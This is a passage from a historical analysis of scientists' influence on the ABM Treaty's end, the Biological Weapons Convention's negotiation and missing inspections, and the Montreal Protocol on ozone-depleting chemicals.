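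In the late 1990s the Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence against countries with a few missiles, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV required, and the treaty ended in June 2002. In an occasional paper that March, Pugwash (2002) blamed American domestic politics, arguing that a small but well-placed group of senators had used their control of Congress to press for missile defence and for leaving the treaty. Maurer sees the withdrawal as the natural outcome of the original bargain, since the treaty's hawkish supporters had always regarded it as temporary. Both explanations fit the record. Most of the experts who had promoted the idea that defences were dangerous still believed it in 2002, but the treaty had also depended on supporters who never believed it, and by then they saw no further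 use for the treaty.

The idea therefore lasted thirty years in binding law and outlasted the Soviet Union by a decade. The American withdrawal did not immediately set off the rapid arms race that the theory predicts. In 2010 the United States and Russia agreed to cut their strategic forces to the lowest levels in decades. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the American defences were far too small to stop Russian retaliation, and in 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to the withdrawal. Von Hippel and colleagues note that the Trump administration now proposes to place interceptors in orbit, which Article V would have prohibited.

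## The Biological Weapons Convention: the ban was adopted and the inspections were not

Six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. Satellites could check compliance with the ABM Treaty by photographing interceptor sites, but they cannot show whether a fermentation tank holds vaccine or anthrax. A group of biologists formed under Pugwash in 1964 worked on that problem for five years. Its members and successors sent inspectors into laboratories on both sides of the Iron Curtain, but governments adopted the ban without inspections.

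### The biologists' group

The fullest account of the group is Robinson (1998), *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*. Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist, joined the work in the late 1960s, so he was describing colleagues. But he used printed records where he could and called his conclusions tentative.

Pugwash took up chemical and biological weapons because of accusations that American forces had spread disease in the Korean War, which no body trusted by both sides had investigated. In August 1959, 26 people from East and West met in Nova Scotia to discuss these weapons. Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist at the World Health Organization (WHO), helped plan the meeting. In the resulting statement, *Pugwash International Conference of Scientists*, Thibault, Lwoff and colleagues (1959) warned that any nation might make such weapons, and that inspection would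 be "incomparably more difficult" than for atomic ones. They urged all states to join the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. They also wanted governments to end secrecy in microbiological research, and suggested a permanent United Nations commission that could investigate accusations impartially.

Physicists dominated Pugwash, and in 1962 one of its working groups concluded that the procedures for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for biological ones. Robinson found this astonishing and thought the biologists needed their own forum. They began planning one on a beach during the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had just visited the Western European Union, a defence organisation whose inspectors checked production records at laboratories in its mainland member states.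 He, Kaplan and four others proposed trying similar inspections in a few Western, Eastern and neutral countries.

The Pugwash study group on biological warfare held its first meeting a year later, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia. Its main figures included Kaplan, Meselson, the Swede Carl-Göran Hedén, the Czech Ivan Málek, the Dane Ole Maaløe and the British immunologist John Humphrey. The group met seven times up to 1969, with 64 participants from 16 countries. No Soviet scientist joined the steering committee until 1974, two years after the convention.

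### Fourteen laboratories

The group tried out its inspections at four laboratories, in Stockholm, Copenhagen, Vienna and Prague. It then needed money and full-time staff, which Sweden soon provided. The Swedish government had asked Pugwash and others how to set up a peace research institute, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) opened in July 1966 with a biological weapons project at the centre of its programme. The study group had already recommended that SIPRI take over its work. Pugwash kept the group going for its "political aims", but SIPRI soon declined to be supervised by it, and by 1970 so many members were working with SIPRI that the group had little reason to meet separately.

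SIPRI's *Technical Aspects of Early Warning and Verification* (1975) describes the larger trial, which ran from 1968 to mid-1969. SIPRI asked 22 laboratories and factories in nine European countries to admit inspectors, and 14 agreed, including vaccine producers in England, France and Yugoslavia and research institutes in Prague, Warsaw and Tübingen. None did secret work, and SIPRI admitted it had picked "rather easy cases" where it had personal contacts.

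Before each visit, the laboratory's director received a questionnaire on its buildings, staff, equipment, vaccinations and the quantities of microbes it grew. Two scientists and a secretary then usually spent a day or two on the site, meeting the heads of departments, touring the premises and talking to the workers. They pledged not to reveal trade secrets and found they did not need to, because an experienced inspector could judge a plant's capacity from a few critical features. No laboratory that agreed to a visit refused to show them anything they thought relevant. The exercise cost SIPRI about $11,000, although one large Western factory spent almost as much on its visit.

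The inspectors were looking for signs that a laboratory could produce 10 kilograms of microbial paste, an amount SIPRI later judged far too small for a serious military capability. SIPRI considered having one team secretly prepare such production to see whether another team noticed, but dropped the idea because it would have cost about $100,000. Instead, it asked people involved in the project to imagine a laboratory that the same team had already inspected five times, with full access to its records, and to estimate how likely an unannounced visit was to expose secret production. The 51 people who gave a figure put the chance at about one in two, on average. Those who had not taken part in the inspections gave lower estimates than those who had.

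SIPRI also worked out how often inspectors should come. Twice a year, a central office would throw a die for each laboratory. The most worrying laboratories would receive a visit on any number from one to five, and the least worrying only on a one. Let v be the chance of a visit at each throw, d the chance that a visit exposes the evasion, and n the number of throws. The chance of discovery is then

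P = 1 − (1 − vd)ⁿ

With d at one half, the scheme gives these results.

| Type of laboratory | Chance of a visit at each throw | Discovery within one year | Discovery within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant, closed to outsiders, able to switch to weapons within six months without new staff | 5 in 6 | 66% | 96% |
| Middle category | 3 in 6 | 44% | 82% |
| Ordinary laboratory equipped to handle dangerous microbes | 1 in 6 | 16% | 41% |

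These figures are optimistic because the formula treats each visit as an independent chance of detection, whereas a laboratory that deceives inspectors once can probably do so again in the same way. A director could also keep false records, or turn inspectors away by claiming a risk of infection. More seriously, SIPRI itself thought a government was less likely to make weapons as a sideline in a civilian plant than in a completely isolated one, so the trial tested inspection where cheating was less likely. SIPRI concluded only that "a substantial measure" of on-site verification was possible if inspectors had documents, free access and the right to arrive at short notice, or could live on the site. That weakens the claim that nobody could inspect biology at all, which was close to the position taken in the 1959 statement.

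### Britain separates germs from gas

While the inspectors were travelling, Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Labour minister Fred Mulley told the cabinet on 12 July 1968 that progress on chemical weapons was difficult because the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol. The United States was also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. On 6 August Britain submitted its working paper to the disarmament committee in Geneva.

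The Pugwash group had reached the same view in October 1965. It decided against adding chemical weapons to its work because too many armies already relied on them. Biological weapons were less developed, and governments might still agree to stop. SIPRI staff later told British ministers about the trial inspections and encouraged them to go ahead. Robinson considers that Pugwash "can justifiably claim" to have promoted the British initiative. But ministers already had the initiative in mind when SIPRI encouraged it, and the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg had proposed a separate treaty in the *Washington Post* in 1966. The scientists also disagreed about separating the two kinds of weapon. Another Pugwash working group had warned in 1965 that they formed a "continuous spectrum", and SIPRI publicly opposed the separation after encouraging it in private, because it feared that a treaty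 on biological weapons alone would seem to condone chemical weapons.

The United Nations report of 1969 is better documented, but there is less evidence that it had an effect. The secretary-general appointed 14 experts to describe the effects of chemical and biological weapons, and in February, at his invitation, SIPRI sent them early drafts of its own study. The WHO's submission came from a group assembled by Kaplan that included Robinson. The experts' report appeared at the start of July. Hansard (1969) records that Mulley tabled a draft convention in Geneva on 10 July, along with a draft Security Council resolution. The Foreign Office had been working on the text for months, so the report can at most have helped win support for it.

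In late May, Humphrey had spent about an hour with the official responsible for drafting the convention. The official agreed that Britain's earlier criticism of the Geneva Protocol had been a tactical mistake, but he had already written a new preamble that left the criticism out. In October, an official at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) wrote to Meselson that he had read the proceedings of Meselson's conference on chemical and biological warfare with "the greatest interest", and singled out the sections on chemicals. These exchanges show that the scientists had access to the drafters, who took them seriously, but there is no evidence in them of a binding clause that the scientists changed.

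### Meselson, Kissinger and Nixon

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Robinson regards Kissinger as the main influence on that decision, and traces Kissinger's first serious contact with the idea to May 1967 in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia. Kissinger was there for a Pugwash meeting on European security, while the biological group met in the same town. Meselson, his colleague at Harvard, explained the group's thinking to him.

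This is one of the better-documented routes from Pugwash to a head of government, because the people, place and date are known. But Kissinger and Meselson worked at the same university and could have talked without going to Czechoslovakia. Meselson's interest in the subject also came partly from the American government, since he began studying it in the summer of 1963 while working at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. At most, Pugwash gave him a tested set of ideas and an early opportunity to present them.

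Three weeks before Nixon's announcement, Meselson thought that work on a biological weapons convention should wait until the United States had ratified the Geneva Protocol. He influenced American policy, and the treaty followed from that policy sooner than he had planned.

Meselson's influence is easier to see in the decision on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as the one that causes botulism. Toxins do not multiply or spread from person to person, so the Army could treat them as chemicals and go on growing bacteria to make them. Nixon's November announcement had not settled whether they were banned. Meselson wrote a memorandum arguing that the United States should renounce them, and Humphrey (1970) told him on 3 February that he found the reasoning sound. Nixon renounced toxins on 14 February. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson,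 attributes that decision to him alone. An interviewer introducing a guest may exaggerate, and officials were debating the same question, but Meselson had argued for renouncing toxins before Nixon did so.

### Moscow changes its position

*Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (Pandora Report, 2025) recounts that Soviet diplomats had opposed a separate biological treaty and wanted one convention to cover chemical weapons as well. On 30 March 1971 they presented a draft that dealt with biological weapons and toxins alone. Without that change of position, there would have been no convention in 1972.

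Scientists probably had little to do with Moscow's agreement to a separate ban on biological weapons. Robinson names Kissinger and Mulley as the officials the group reached, but names nobody in Moscow. Early in 1970 Millionshchikov, the leading Soviet figure in Pugwash, and the microbiologist Aleksandr Imshenetsky, who had attended the 1959 conference, were keen for British, American and Soviet scientists to sign a joint letter. Humphrey's draft covered both chemical and biological weapons, so even this effort did not press Moscow to treat them separately.

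The Soviet leadership had simpler reasons to agree. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons, and the treaty would bind it to that promise without requiring inspections in the Soviet Union. By February 1971, when Pugwash gathered 25 specialists in Geneva to discuss how to detect microbes quickly, the negotiating governments were already deciding against serious verification. Robinson says the superpowers accepted this "for quite different reasons". The Americans had given up biological warfare and had little to lose if others cheated, while the Soviets, as later became clear, had something to hide.

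The British draft of 1969 explicitly banned the use of biological weapons and would have allowed a country that believed it had been attacked with them to ask the United Nations secretary-general to investigate. The two superpowers left both provisions out of the identical drafts they tabled in August 1971. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* includes the press headline "UK refuses to sponsor germ war ban draft". Britain and Canada proposed changes. The General Assembly approved the convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, according to Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. Britain still signed the final version in 1972.

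### What the text says

Article I forbids the parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A government may grow anthrax to make a vaccine, but not in quantities that only a weapon would require. The article does not list banned organisms, so the ban covers even a microbe that nobody has yet discovered or engineered, as soon as someone intends it for war. The article also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents.

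| Provision | What it does | Connection with scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Article I, ban by purpose | Covers future agents and allows medical research | Fits their concern with research that serves both medicine and war, but the wording came through British drafts |
| Article I, toxins | Closes the gap between germs and gas | Follows Nixon's 1970 decision, which Meselson argued for |
| Article V | Parties consult one another about problems | None shown |
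| Article VI | Complaints go to the Security Council | Replaced inspection, and the British plan for investigations |
| Article IX | Parties must negotiate a ban on chemical weapons | Matches SIPRI's wish to keep the two subjects together |
| Article X | Parties cooperate in peaceful biology | SIPRI saw this as a way to build confidence |

The word "toxins" is the best evidence that a scientist influenced the binding text. The 1969 British draft did not cover toxins, and Britain added them in 1970, after Nixon had renounced them. It is harder to say who was responsible for banning agents by purpose instead of by list. Anyone who understood microbiology would have seen that a list would not work, because doctors and armies use the same organisms. Government scientists and drafters could have seen this without Pugwash.

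Under Article VI the Security Council judges complaints, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The convention therefore gave no practical remedy against the Soviet Union, the party most likely to break it on a large scale. The 1959 idea of an impartial scientific body had more success outside the treaty. In the 1980s the United Nations gave its secretary-general the power to investigate alleged use, and his experts confirmed that Iraq had used mustard gas against Iran.

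### Did governments give up anything they wanted?

Governments may have agreed to the ban because their armed forces did not value biological weapons. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the October draft of an interdepartmental review for Nixon, noted that germs take time to incubate and are generally not considered useful where a battle requires quick results. Pugwash's own biological group wrote in 1965 that the weapons were not yet operational "for any but limited military ends".

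The history of the chemical weapons ban supports this explanation. Many of the same scientists worked on both subjects with similar methods, and from 1977 they also carried out trial inspections in chemical factories. Armies wanted to keep their chemical weapons, and a treaty banning them took until 1993. That treaty has an international inspectorate. If scientists' arguments had decided whether a treaty included inspection, the two conventions should be more alike.

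Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, describes an "unprecedented assimilation" of chemical and biological weapons by the military and the CIA in the 1950s and 1960s, with a large network of laboratories, test sites and factories, so "valued little" is too simple a description of the American programme. The October draft also warned that a small quantity of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles. A country with nuclear weapons did not need that ability, but a poor country might want it. Málek made this argument for the Pugwash group in 1964, reporting that biological weapons would increase the number of nations able to cause mass destruction. The scientists therefore gave a nuclear power a self-interested reason to support a worldwide ban.

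Public pressure was also growing. Congress held hearings, and in April 1969 an American newspaper editorial, reproduced in CBW Events, asked why precautions had failed when chemical weapons tests killed sheep in Utah. Nixon would probably have cut the biological programme in any case. But without Meselson and his colleagues, he might have kept toxins or a reserve stockpile, and Britain might have waited longer to propose a separate treaty. A ban without inspections would probably still have come in the 1970s, because the governments that wanted it gave up little and the government that meant to break it had no reason to object.

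### Scientists on both sides

The Soviet Union signed the convention, acted as one of its three depositaries, and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme with the help of leading scientists. The molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, later a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged the leadership in the early 1970s to apply the new techniques of genetics to weapons. The government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed thousands of specialists. Ovchinnikov had the access to power that Adler and Haas consider decisive, and he used it against the purpose of the treaty.

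Haas's theory is consistent with this, because an epistemic community is defined partly by its values, and Ovchinnikov did not share those of the Pugwash group. But his case shows that people with the same expertise can want different policies. Some scientists had moved between weapons work and arms control before. Mikhail Dubinin, who helped to draft the 1959 Pugwash statement, had long been associated with Soviet preparations for chemical warfare. At the conference he revealed how poisonous a secret class of nerve agents was, some twenty years before the United States Army published its own estimate.

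In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory. During the 1980s Meselson judged the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team to the city, and its work showed that the laboratory was the source. Guthrie (2025), in a presentation for Pugwash, lists "Confirming Sverdlovsk allegations" among the movement's achievements. But the confirmation came thirteen years after the outbreak, and only after President Yeltsin's government had admitted the violation. Meselson had been careful with the evidence he had, but trust between scientists was no substitute for a right to visit the site.

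It is uncertain whether SIPRI's kind of inspection would have exposed the programme. Visits to declared laboratories would have missed the military sites, which the Soviet government would not have declared. Biopreparat is a better test, since it claimed to be civilian and its institutes resembled the places SIPRI had inspected. When American and British teams visited four of them in January 1991, they found evidence of offensive work despite their hosts' denials. However, the teams had information from a defector, which ordinary inspectors would not have had.

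### Attempts to add inspection

After 1972 the parties tried several times to make up for the convention's lack of inspections. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and they later expanded the exchange, but it is voluntary and nobody checks the answers. In 1995 an Ad Hoc Group open to all parties began to negotiate a binding protocol with declarations and visits. Pugwash held workshops in Geneva for the negotiators. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk, and the negotiations collapsed.

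Russia made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under Article VI in 2022, alleging that the United States was running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. It offered no convincing evidence, and the Council declined to open an investigation. That December, the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Kazakhstan has proposed an international agency for biological safety, and The Trench's *Biological weapons* was still covering the proposal five years later. In 2026 the convention still has no inspectors, although it had 189 parties by May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), a volume from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg.

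Dando and Whitby (2025), two British specialists, think the Biological Weapons Convention is unlikely to be strengthened rapidly at present. They expect that when an opportunity comes, the parties will need declarations, visits and inspections like those in the chemical treaty. SIPRI's teams tested the first versions of all three, with a questionnaire and two inspectors, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed.

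## The Montreal Protocol on ozone: scientists inside governments and an agreement built to be revised

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, signed on 16 September 1987, was at first weaker than scientists thought necessary, as was the Biological Weapons Convention. Parties to the convention have spent forty years trying to add the inspections that scientists wanted, but the protocol's parties turned a planned cut of 50 per cent into a complete phase-out in less than three years. Scientists also had a larger part in the protocol from the start, because hardly anyone outside a few laboratories had reason to suspect that spray cans and refrigerators could damage the upper atmosphere.

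### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between 15 and 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases made of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they do not burn, are not poisonous and react with almost nothing.

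Their stability causes the trouble. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a pair of reactions:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and forms chlorine monoxide (ClO). The ClO then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound.

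A faster version of this process occurs over Antarctica. In the winter darkness the air becomes so cold that thin clouds of ice and nitric acid form in the stratosphere. The stable compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in September, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy most of the ozone at some altitudes within weeks. Nobody had predicted this when governments began to negotiate.

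### Why a freeze on emissions was not enough

CFCs last so long that their concentration depends on decades of past emissions. Let C be the concentration of a gas, E the amount that emissions add each year and τ (tau) its average lifetime in years. Natural processes remove about C/τ each year, so

yearly change in C = E − C/τ

The concentration stops rising only when removal matches emissions, which happens at C = E × τ.

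The lifetimes, concentrations and yearly rises below come from the 1990 first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The other numbers are calculated from them. Concentrations are in parts per trillion.

| | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 65 years | 130 years |
| Concentration in 1990 | 280 | 484 |
| Natural removal each year | 4.3 | 3.7 |
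| Rise each year | 9.5 | 17 |
| Emissions each year (removal plus rise) | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Eventual concentration if emissions stay the same | about 900 | about 2,700 |
| Eventual concentration if emissions halve | about 450 | about 1,350 |
| Cut needed to hold the 1990 concentration | 69% | 82% |

A freeze on emissions would eventually have let the concentration of CFC-12 rise more than fivefold. After fifty years it would have reached about two and a half times the 1990 level. Even with emissions at half their 1990 rate, it would eventually have almost tripled. The IPCC estimated that stable concentrations would require cuts of 70 to 75 per cent for CFC-11 and 75 to 85 per cent for CFC-12, and people in the 1987 debate commonly spoke of 85 per cent. Scientists now put the lifetimes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at about 52 and 102 years, which would lower the cuts in the table to 64 and 78 per cent.

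### From a hypothesis to a framework

The British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air in the early 1970s with an instrument he had designed. He assumed they were harmless, according to Haas's study of the ozone case, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in *Nature* in June 1974 that the gases would reach the stratosphere, where their chlorine would destroy ozone. The hypothesis received little publicity until September, when they presented it to the American Chemical Society and called for an end to CFC releases. World production had risen from 150,000 tonnes in 1960 to more than 800,000 in 1974, according to *ozone diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on the work of Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator.

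In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American use. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Spray cans were easier to regulate than other uses because cheap substitutes already existed. Other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production had nearly returned to its 1974 level.

Meanwhile forecasts of the damage became less alarming. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences expected continued emissions to remove about 16 per cent of the ozone layer eventually, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 per cent. Haas counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes in the stratosphere, and most models included no more than about 150 of them. The results also depended on the assumed growth in emissions. With growth of 2.5 per cent a year, models projected 90 per cent more harm to public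 health than with growth of 1.2 per cent. Over the century the models covered, emissions would grow twelvefold at the higher rate and little more than threefold at the lower.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) opened treaty talks in 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, known as the Toronto Group after a meeting that Canada had hosted, wanted other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans, as they had already done. The European Community (EC) preferred a limit on production capacity, like the one it had adopted in 1980. European factories had plenty of spare capacity, so the limit would not have restricted them for years.

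In March 1985 the governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer anyway. They promised to cooperate on research and monitoring and to exchange information, but accepted no limit on any chemical. A separate resolution asked UNEP to continue the talks and aim for binding controls by 1987.

Lawyers call this design a framework convention, to which parties can later add protocols with specific obligations. Governments that disagreed about controls could still sign, and once they had, they no longer needed to argue over whether the ozone layer deserved protection. The risk is that parties never get beyond the framework, or add a protocol that achieves little. Climate negotiators followed the same design, with a convention in 1992 and a protocol at Kyoto in 1997, yet global greenhouse gas emissions kept rising. The design alone therefore cannot explain the Montreal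 Protocol's success.

### What the negotiators knew in 1987

Two months after the Vienna signing, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Scientists had three main explanations for this "ozone hole". Some blamed chlorine from CFCs reacting on cloud particles. Others thought changing winds were carrying ozone-poor air up from below. Still others thought a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone.

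In August and September 1987 NASA, the American space agency, flew instruments into the ozone hole from southern Chile. The measurements showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. The team announced its findings on 30 September, two weeks after diplomats had signed the Protocol. In October the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial chlorine was largely responsible. The following March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA's Robert Watson, confirmed this and reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere.

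When the diplomats signed, scientists had not yet settled the cause of the hole or shown that ozone was declining worldwide. Benedick later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. The delegates relied on laboratory chemistry, measurements showing that CFCs were accumulating, and computer forecasts. In April 1987 UNEP had brought modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare what their models predicted under different control plans. The results agreed well enough for Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian microbiologist who headed UNEP, to tell the negotiators that month that opponents of controls could no longer hide behind scientific disagreement.

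The agreement was a compromise. In November 1986 the United States had proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the EC had at first offered little more than a freeze. The Protocol froze the five main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and required cuts of 20 per cent from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. It also froze three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay their cuts for ten years. The figure of 50 per cent did not come from a scientific calculation, and the delegates had good reason to know that a cut of that size would not stop chlorine from building up.

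### Haas's argument

Haas credits the agreement to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, which he regards as an epistemic community. Its members gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both form their policies. They persuaded individuals and held the posts through which advice and proposals passed, which Haas calls the capture of decision-making channels. In his account, their most important achievement was changing the positions of the United States government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, which altered the conditions under which other governments and companies had to decide.

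A chart from the University of Louvain, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists the people Haas counted as members. They include Rowland, Molina, McElroy, Farman, Watson and the Dutch meteorologist Paul Crutzen, as well as Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) organised studies of skin cancer, crop damage and the cost of controls. In 1986 EPA and UNEP jointly published research on the effects of ozone loss. Tolba could put the scientists' findings directly to governments.

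The moves came in this order.

| Who moved | What they did | When |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Banned most CFC spray cans | 1978 |
| DuPont | Accepted an international limit on CFCs | September 1986 |
| United States | Proposed eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent | November 1986 |
| West Germany | Sought to eliminate CFCs by 2000 | May 1987 |
| European Community | Accepted a 50 per cent cut | September 1987 |
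| DuPont | Announced that it would stop making CFCs | March 1988 |
| Britain | Called for faster international cuts | Autumn 1988 |
| European Community | Agreed to end CFC use by 2000 | March 1989 |
| Parties to the Protocol | Agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000 | June 1990 |

The American government moved before the Europeans, and Haas's network was strongest in Washington, which supports his case. The British case shows that access to power mattered more than scientific quality. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, but their government was protective of the chemical company ICI and was the main obstacle within the EC. EC procedure also helped to weaken British resistance. A committee of the previous, current and next holders of the EC's rotating presidency drafted the Community's position, and Britain left that committee in the summer of 1987. The remaining members could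 then support stricter controls, although Britain could still block a decision in the full committee.

Haas interviewed more than 35 people between 1988 and 1990, when their memories were fresh but the Protocol was already a celebrated success. One scientist from a campaigning organisation told him that the network's opponents were "Martians" with different values, which supports the idea of a community with shared beliefs. The membership list is less convincing because it includes Benedick, a career diplomat. If officials who adopted the scientists' aims count as members, it is unsurprising that members shaped official policy.

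The American government also faced pressure from a lawsuit and from Congress. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which later set up the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, had sued EPA in 1984 and obtained a deadline for deciding whether to regulate CFCs. Senator John Chafee introduced bills to cut American use, and Benedick told him at a hearing in May 1987 that the bills had helped in the negotiations. If the United States was going to regulate CFCs at home, its government and industry had reason to want foreign competitors bound as well.

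### Two replies

The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that scientists agreed on too little in 1987 for their consensus to explain the Protocol. Americans and Europeans had read the same international assessment, which NASA and other bodies published in 1986, and many European officials concluded from it that they could wait. Litfin emphasised "knowledge brokers", often officials rather than researchers, who chose how to present the findings.

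Forecasts of ozone loss had gone up and down for a decade, but anyone could work out future chlorine levels from emissions and the chemicals' lifetimes. Officials who chose to present the problem as a build-up of chlorine therefore did not need to defend a disputed forecast. To stop chlorine rising, emissions had to fall by about 85 per cent, whatever the models predicted for ozone. Litfin also argues that the Antarctic ozone hole made people more willing to act as a precaution, even though the delegates had formally set it aside.

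Litfin's account fits the 1987 agreement better than Haas's, because governments accepted a 50 per cent cut while scientists still disagreed about the most dramatic evidence. Haas's emphasis on scientific agreement is more convincing for the next three years. The Stratospheric Ozone Review Group, a British government panel, published reports in 1987 and 1988, and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, a trained chemist, changed her government's policy after the second. Within a year of the Ozone Trends Panel's findings, the EC agreed to end CFC use.

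Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to formal assessments than to individual discoveries or persuasive scientists. Officially backed assessments with many contributors made it harder for governments to rely on whichever study suited them. But Parson thinks judgements about substitutes for CFCs mattered as much as judgements about ozone. Until 1987, CFC producers held most of the knowledge about substitutes and had little reason to say that replacing their product would be easy.

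After the signing, a panel of technical experts, many of them from companies that used CFCs, assessed how far CFC use could be cut. Electronics manufacturers, for example, cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, but some found that they could use water instead or change the process so that the boards did not need cleaning. In 1989 the panel reported that it was technically feasible to cut the controlled CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. Haas's scientists could explain why a phase-out was desirable, but they could not have told ministers whether a refrigerator factory could manage one.

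### DuPont's interests

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It largely abandoned research on substitutes around 1980, when new American regulation became less likely, and resumed it in 1986. That September it announced support for an international limit, two months before the American government proposed deep cuts.

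In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity in regulating CFCs. CFCs earned modest profits, and many companies could make them. Substitutes would be more expensive and harder to make, and customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont had also lost much of its spray-can business to the 1978 US ban, while its European competitors kept theirs. A treaty would put the same limits on everyone. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), Falkner argues that regulation pushed companies to innovate, but that their control of the technology also gave them influence over what regulators could achieve.

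These interests explain DuPont's change of position in 1986 quite well, but they do not explain how far the Protocol went. The company had supported limits on growth, but not the large cuts that the American government then sought. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. The Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont said it would phase out CFC production. Its commercial position had changed little in those three weeks. DuPont may have feared lawsuits and tougher laws more than damage to the ozone layer, but the scientists' findings created those risks too.

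National interest is the other strong rival explanation. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) cites EPA estimates that the Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. By the same estimates, the country would have gained even if it had acted alone. A government with those figures hardly needed persuasion, but it had them only because scientists had linked the chemicals in refrigerators to skin cancer and EPA officials had estimated the harm in dollars. Haas says experts influence policy in this way.

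### Without the scientists

If Molina and Rowland had not linked CFCs to ozone loss, someone else would probably have done so within a few years. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone published a paper on chlorine and ozone in the same year as theirs. If nobody had made the connection with CFCs, the Antarctic measurements of 1985 would have started a search for the cause, but without a decade of laboratory work to draw on. A treaty might then have come about five years later. At the 1990 rate of increase, five more years would have added about 85 parts per trillion of CFC-12, which natural processes would have taken some twenty years to remove even if emissions had stopped.

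The effect of scientists as advocates is harder to estimate. Without the officials and scientists in Haas's network, the United States would probably still have supported some international limit, because of the lawsuit, the bills in Congress and DuPont's position. It would probably have asked for a cut of less than 95 per cent, and a treaty that began with a freeze would have been a likely outcome in 1987. Since the parties could strengthen it later, the difference by the mid-1990s might have been small. Another difficulty is that much of the evidence comes from people who took part, as it does for Pugwash. For example, *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) presents work by scientists, diplomats, regulators and activists closely involved in protecting the ozone layer and the climate.

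### Tightening the controls without a new treaty

The parties could strengthen the Protocol quickly because its drafters had expected the 1987 limits to become outdated. Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, on the basis of current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of experts.

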